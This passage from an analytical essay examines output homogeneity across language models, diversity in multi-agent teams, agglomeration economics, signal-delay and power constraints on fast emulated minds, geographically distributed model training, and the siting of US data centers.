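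These scores exaggerate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Others included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Changing the prompt could also increase the variety.

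Neither team collected human answers for comparison, but Wenger and Kenett did in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). Using standard creativity tests, they found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did. Better prompts may not fully solve this. In *IDEAFix* (2026), better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models still converged on similar solutions, mostly involving digital technology.

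### Do mixed groups do better?

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how similarity reduces the value of a large group. If each pair of N agents has a correlation of ρ, the group contains as much independent evidence as

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

agents with no correlation. With ρ = 0.5, ten agents count as 1.8, and a million count as 2. Adding copies can't raise the total above 1/ρ, but adding agents that think differently can, because it lowers ρ.

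Bertalanič and Fortuna used this formula and found that 30 debating copies gave answers no more varied than a single agent's on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different model families raised the limit on variety. But agreement is often good when a question has one right answer, so this test doesn't directly measure how well a group would produce new ideas.

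*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Some of this variety was easy to create. Using the same three small models, 12 debating agents solved 87.3% of a set of school math problems with varied personas and 77.8% without them.

Other experiments are less favorable to variety. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that mixed two small models did worse than teams of copies of the better model in six of eight comparisons. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams in a game. All six coordinated worse than teams of copies, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though most scored higher on the basic tasks. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that variety helped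 some kinds of reasoning and hurt others.

How the agents communicate may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), every team made up of copies of a single model failed completely on at least one task, while a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never did. But when the members of mixed teams exchanged full solutions, they lost much of their variety and on average did worse than without interacting. A group with varied knowledge can therefore lose the benefit of it if its members share their work too early.

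### Does variety have to be local?

In human cities, firms need a variety of industries nearby because moving is expensive. Duranton and Puga describe a model in which a young firm doesn't know which production process suits it and can try only those already in use in its city. It starts in a city with many industries, experiments until it finds a process that suits it, and then moves to a cheaper, specialized city. A firm of digital minds could try each process from any location by running a copy of a specialist, so it wouldn't need to start in the diverse city.

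Glaeser and colleagues ask more generally when a network of cities can replace one giant city. A simplified version of their model gives the main result. Suppose each of n cities has L skilled workers, and the number of new ideas in a city is

L^a × (nL)^c

The first term is the effect of local workers and the second is the effect of everyone in the network. Moving all the workers into one city multiplies the total number of ideas by n^(a−1). With ten cities, the total rises by 26% if a = 1.1 and falls by 37% if a = 0.8. It can fall even when a larger network always helps, for example because merging the cities destroys local cultures that produced different ideas.

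When a = 1, location makes no difference. AI instances should be close to this case for any knowledge they can exchange as weights, notes or messages. Instances can search the whole network for an unfamiliar specialist, and an operator can imitate chance meetings by pairing them at random. Groups of instances also don't need distance to stay different, because an operator can keep two groups in the same building from seeing each other's drafts.

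For software, *a* would rise above 1 only where being close adds something the network can't deliver. Shared laboratories and equipment could raise it, as could conversations too fast for long-distance links. Secrecy between companies wouldn't raise it unless the people who leak the secrets also have to live nearby.

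## Signal delay, power and where computing clusters

Software can get most of what it needs over a network, but it still has to wait for signals, which can't travel faster than light. The faster a mind runs, the longer the wait seems. This delay is a reason to put computers close together. But computers also need electricity, and few places can supply several gigawatts, which is a reason to spread them out.

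### How far apart can fast minds meet?

Take a mind that runs s times faster than a human and can put up with a delay of t seconds, as it experiences time. On an ordinary clock the delay is t/s seconds, and in that time a signal has to travel out and back. If c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, the greatest distance to the other mind is

r = (c × t)/(2 × s)

Hanson argues that ems can meet well in virtual reality when signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. Allowing a delay of up to a tenth of a second gives his figure of 15 kilometers for kilo-ems. The engineer Keith Henson, whose proposal Hanson discusses in the blog post *Henson On Ems*, allows up to two seconds, the upper limit for a conversation like a telephone call.

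| Speed of the minds | Greatest distance, 0.1-second tolerance | Greatest distance, 2-second tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 15,000 km | 300,000 km |
| 1,000 times faster | 15 km | 300 km |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 15 m | 300 m |

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so minds running at human speed can meet remotely from almost anywhere. In a given time, a signal in optical fiber travels about two thirds as far as light does in a vacuum.

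The physics is certain, but the size of the predicted city depends on guesses about how fast ems will run and how much delay they will tolerate. Depending on those guesses, kilo-ems might have to fit into one town or could spread over a region. Hanson expects kilo-em speed to be typical, with other common speeds about eight times faster or slower. Each eightfold increase in speed would cut the tolerable distance by a factor of eight and the area by a factor of 64. Hanson suggests that cities may separate into regions for different speeds.

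### What would hold an em city together?

Henson imagines communities of ems that run a million times faster than humans. Each em occupies a cube 10 centimeters wide, and the cubes form a single layer on a sphere in the deep ocean. No two ems can be more than 300 meters apart, so the sphere is 300 meters in diameter (Hanson's summary gives this figure as the radius). Its surface is about 283,000 square meters, enough for 28 million ems. Ems ten times faster would have a community a hundredth as large. Henson thinks people would choose such speeds because quick thinking is sexually attractive, so everyone would try to think faster than their rivals.

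Hanson replies that ems don't reproduce through sex, so competition would not favor ems who spend heavily on it. Running a million times faster should also cost about a million times more. More importantly, he denies that communication delays have determined the size of cities or cultures. Cultures held together when messages took weeks, and city size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour.

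This reply is a problem for Hanson's own forecast. If commuting set the size of human cities and ems don't commute, something else has to keep ems together.

Delay is still the most plausible candidate, because short delays let ems meet often, as short commutes do for people. But delay is a weaker constraint than commuting. At 150 kilometers, a kilo-em waits one subjective second for a reply. A round trip through fiber to the far side of the world takes about 0.2 seconds, which a kilo-em would experience as just over three minutes. That is too slow for a conversation but faster than most people answer email. An em could also send a copy of itself to a distant meeting, though the two couldn't merge afterward.

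Only ems who talk to each other constantly therefore need to be close. A thousand teams whose members talk mostly to each other could be in a thousand places. Delay would draw them into one large city only if their contacts overlapped, so that each team needed to be near a few others, and those near others still. Hanson expects something like this, with the ems whose tasks are most interconnected in city centers, but we can't tell from delay how far the chain would extend. Shared power and cooling could also bring unrelated teams to the same site.

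### Power and cooling in an em city

Henson gives each em 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of a human brain, to run a million times as fast. The hardware would have to use only a thousandth as much energy per thought as a brain does. Even at that efficiency, Henson puts the community's total power at 540 gigawatts. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, cite an estimate that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity. Total American electricity use therefore averaged about 457 gigawatts, less than Henson's single sphere would need.

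All this power turns into heat. Henson would pump a liter of water per second past each em, which would warm the water by about 5°C. Hanson suggests pumping in an ice slurry and removing nearly boiling water. A kilogram of slurry that goes in half frozen and comes out near 100°C absorbs about 28 times as much heat as a kilogram of water that warms by 5°C, but the ems' hardware would have to work at the same high temperatures.

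Hanson estimates that branching cooling pipes would fill roughly half of a city's volume. Doubling the city's volume to make room for them, while keeping its shape, would lengthen the distances across it by only 26%. In *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson expects air cooling at the edges of the city, water cooling closer in and perhaps molten salt near the center. In *Infrastructure*, a chapter of his book, he says that high rents would also push builders to go higher and deeper, and to use denser computers even if these cost more. This gives reason to expect density where ems value a central location, but it doesn't show how many ems would want one.

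A rough calculation suggests that power could limit a kilo-em city before signal delay does. A circle 15 kilometers across, small enough for any two kilo-ems in it to meet comfortably, covers about 177 square kilometers. At Hanson's density, one layer would hold about 18 billion ems. If power is proportional to speed, each would use 20 watts, for a total of about 350 gigawatts. Hanson's trillion-em community would need only 57 layers, less than six meters of hardware, not counting pipes. But it would use 20,000 gigawatts, more than 40 times average American electricity use. More efficient hardware would lower this figure, and Hanson expects large improvements.

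### Moving data instead of power

When a site runs short of power, a company can bring in more over transmission lines, or it can put computers where there is spare power and connect them by fiber. Fiber is usually the better choice when a job uses a lot of electricity for each bit it sends and can tolerate the delay.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt network of data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Linking the sites would take 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Bringing the same power to a single site would be much harder. The highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, and requests to connect more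 than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI doesn't expect those particular plants to be available, but the example shows that connecting distant data centers would add little to their cost.

Signal delay barely slows AI agents, which alternate between writing text and using tools such as search engines. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel through 4,000 kilometers of fiber, roughly the width of the United States, and back. If each step of an agent's work takes four seconds, waiting for a reply from the other coast adds 1% to that time. An agent with steps of four milliseconds would spend ten times as long waiting as working, so it would have the same reason as a fast em to be near the agents it works with.

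The chips that run a single instance need to be close together, though the other instances it works with can be almost anywhere. Operators often split a large model over several chips, which exchange results many times for each word. If a word required 200 exchanges, one after another, and each took a 40-millisecond round trip, the exchanges would take eight seconds.

### Training one model at several sites

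Training is harder to spread out because all the chips are working on the same weights. In the simplest method, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and uses part of a batch of data to calculate how the weights should change. The groups then average their results before starting the next step, so one slow link or broken chip can hold up all of them.

Epoch AI tested its 10-gigawatt plan on a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters. Each training step would take about 4.8 seconds, and exchanging data across the 4,800-kilometer network would add about 220 milliseconds, or less than 5%. A signal crosses the network in only 24 milliseconds, but the exchange takes longer because there is so much data to send, even over links that carry 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Bandwidth is therefore a bigger problem than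 distance, and companies can solve it by laying more fiber.

They can also send less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Combining them every 100 steps instead of every step means sending about a hundredth as much data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version, developed by a team at Google, that also continues when some sites are slow or have failed. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, a conventional system that could drop failed chips spent 40% of its time on useful work. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%.

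*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In other tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. Twelve billion parameters is small, though, compared with the two trillion in Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, from 2025. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also reports that DiLoCo reduces communication but combines the sites' work somewhat less well.

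Developers already train some leading models at more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example, and xAI's Grok 3 as a model trained at a single location. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that lets smaller customers train across two data centers 83 kilometers apart, at a time when power, land and permits limit new single sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, November 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link the largest clusters across regions.

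Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power. Long links between sites add ways for a training run to fail, and building in many places requires many permits. A future training method might also need more communication than long links can provide. These are economies of scale within one company, so they give rivals no reason to build nearby.

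### Where companies build data centers

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether American data centers are urban. One of them, *Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025), examines where companies opened data centers in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic and the AI boom. It uses population density, the mix of industries and operating costs to predict which counties new data centers would enter. Colocation companies favored cities, where they could be near customers such as hospitals and financial firms. Every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people had at least one, according to Rice Business' *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?* Cloud companies concentrated their data centers in a few less dense places, where land, electricity and construction cost less.

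In *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting*, Ancona, Lauber Bonomo, Rozhkov and colleagues (2026) mapped 4,283 data centers and found 97.5% of them in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. *Inside the Urban Machine*, an article from their university, NYU Tandon, concludes that the cloud is located downtown.

That slogan goes too far, because metropolitan and micropolitan areas are made up of whole counties, which can include a lot of farmland, and a micropolitan area can have a core town of only 10,000 people. When Ancona and colleagues used the Census Bureau's narrower definition of an urban area, based on population density, the share fell to 73.5%. They also gave every facility equal weight, whether it was a small colocation site or a huge cloud campus. A campus on cheap land at the edge of a metropolitan area is consistent with both studies.

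Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues show the difference more clearly by using census tracts, which are much smaller than counties. Tracts where data centers opened between 2010 and 2023 had an average of 1,534 people per square kilometer. The average fell to 610 for openings in 2024 and 2025, and is 383 for those planned for 2026 to 2030. Tracts without data centers average about 2,080. Developers won't build everything they have announced, but density had already fallen among the data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025. New data centers also need about five times as much power as those from 2010 to 2023, so counting buildings understates how much computing is moving to less dense places.

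Local generating capacity was the strongest predictor of the number of data centers in the main analysis by Ancona and colleagues. An increase of one standard deviation in capacity was associated with about 3.8 times as many data centers. The same increase in IT employment, adjusted for population, was associated with about twice as many, and in broadband quality with 1.6 times as many. When they repeated the analysis by county, broadband quality was the strongest predictor, at 2.8 times as many, while the figure for generating capacity fell to 1.6.

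### How much of the clustering is locational advantage?

Part of the advantage that generating capacity appears to give a location may be an effect of city size. Large cities usually have more capacity, and Ancona and colleagues adjusted IT employment for population but didn't adjust generating capacity.

Capacity also doesn't explain the largest cluster. The Washington area has 610 data centers, more than twice as many as second-place Chicago, but it isn't among the ten metropolitan areas where capacity most raises the model's expected number of data centers. Capacity raises that number most in Houston, which isn't among the ten areas with the most data centers.

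Washington's lead has more to do with history. *Virginia's Data Centers and Economic Development* (Mullin 2023) traces it to MAE-East, an early exchange where internet providers passed traffic to each other. It opened in Washington in the early 1990s and soon extended into Northern Virginia. Equinix built a large data center in Ashburn in 1998, other companies followed, and the region's fiber network grew quickly. More fiber reduced delays, which attracted more companies, whose business paid for more fiber. Cheap electricity and closeness to the federal government also helped. So did a sales tax exemption from 2008, though the cluster already had a long lead by then.

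This is a real agglomeration economy, because each network that joins an exchange makes the exchange more useful to the others. The benefit matters most for work that needs quick connections to many other companies, such as card payments, and much less for training a model. A shortage of land can also limit clustering. By 2023, Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn, was running out of suitable land, and developers were moving to neighboring Prince William County.

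None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to the clustering, but locational advantage and economies of scale probably explain most of it among the newest AI campuses. Agglomeration explains more of it in the colocation market and in Northern Virginia. The figures from Ancona and colleagues also suggest that data centers gain less from large cities than IT workers do. Among cities with at least one data center, a city with twice the population has about 68% more data centers, which means fewer per person. IT jobs rise by about 150% when population doubles, which means more per person.

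Laws can also affect where data centers open. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024, during which 71 countries adopted limits on sending personal data abroad that were at least as strict as the European Union's. Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared openings in these countries before and after adoption with openings in countries that had not yet adopted such limits. Over the full sample, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. In countries whose industries sell more directly to consumers, about 1.3 more data centers opened each year, an increase of a third, and the increase was larger where electricity was cheap.

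Cryptocurrency mines, which these laws don't affect, showed no increase, so a general policy of attracting data centers is an unlikely explanation. But the result for consumer economies comes from one of several ways of dividing the sample, which makes it more likely to be a chance finding. If it holds up, such laws spread data centers across more countries but give companies no reason to spread them out within a country.
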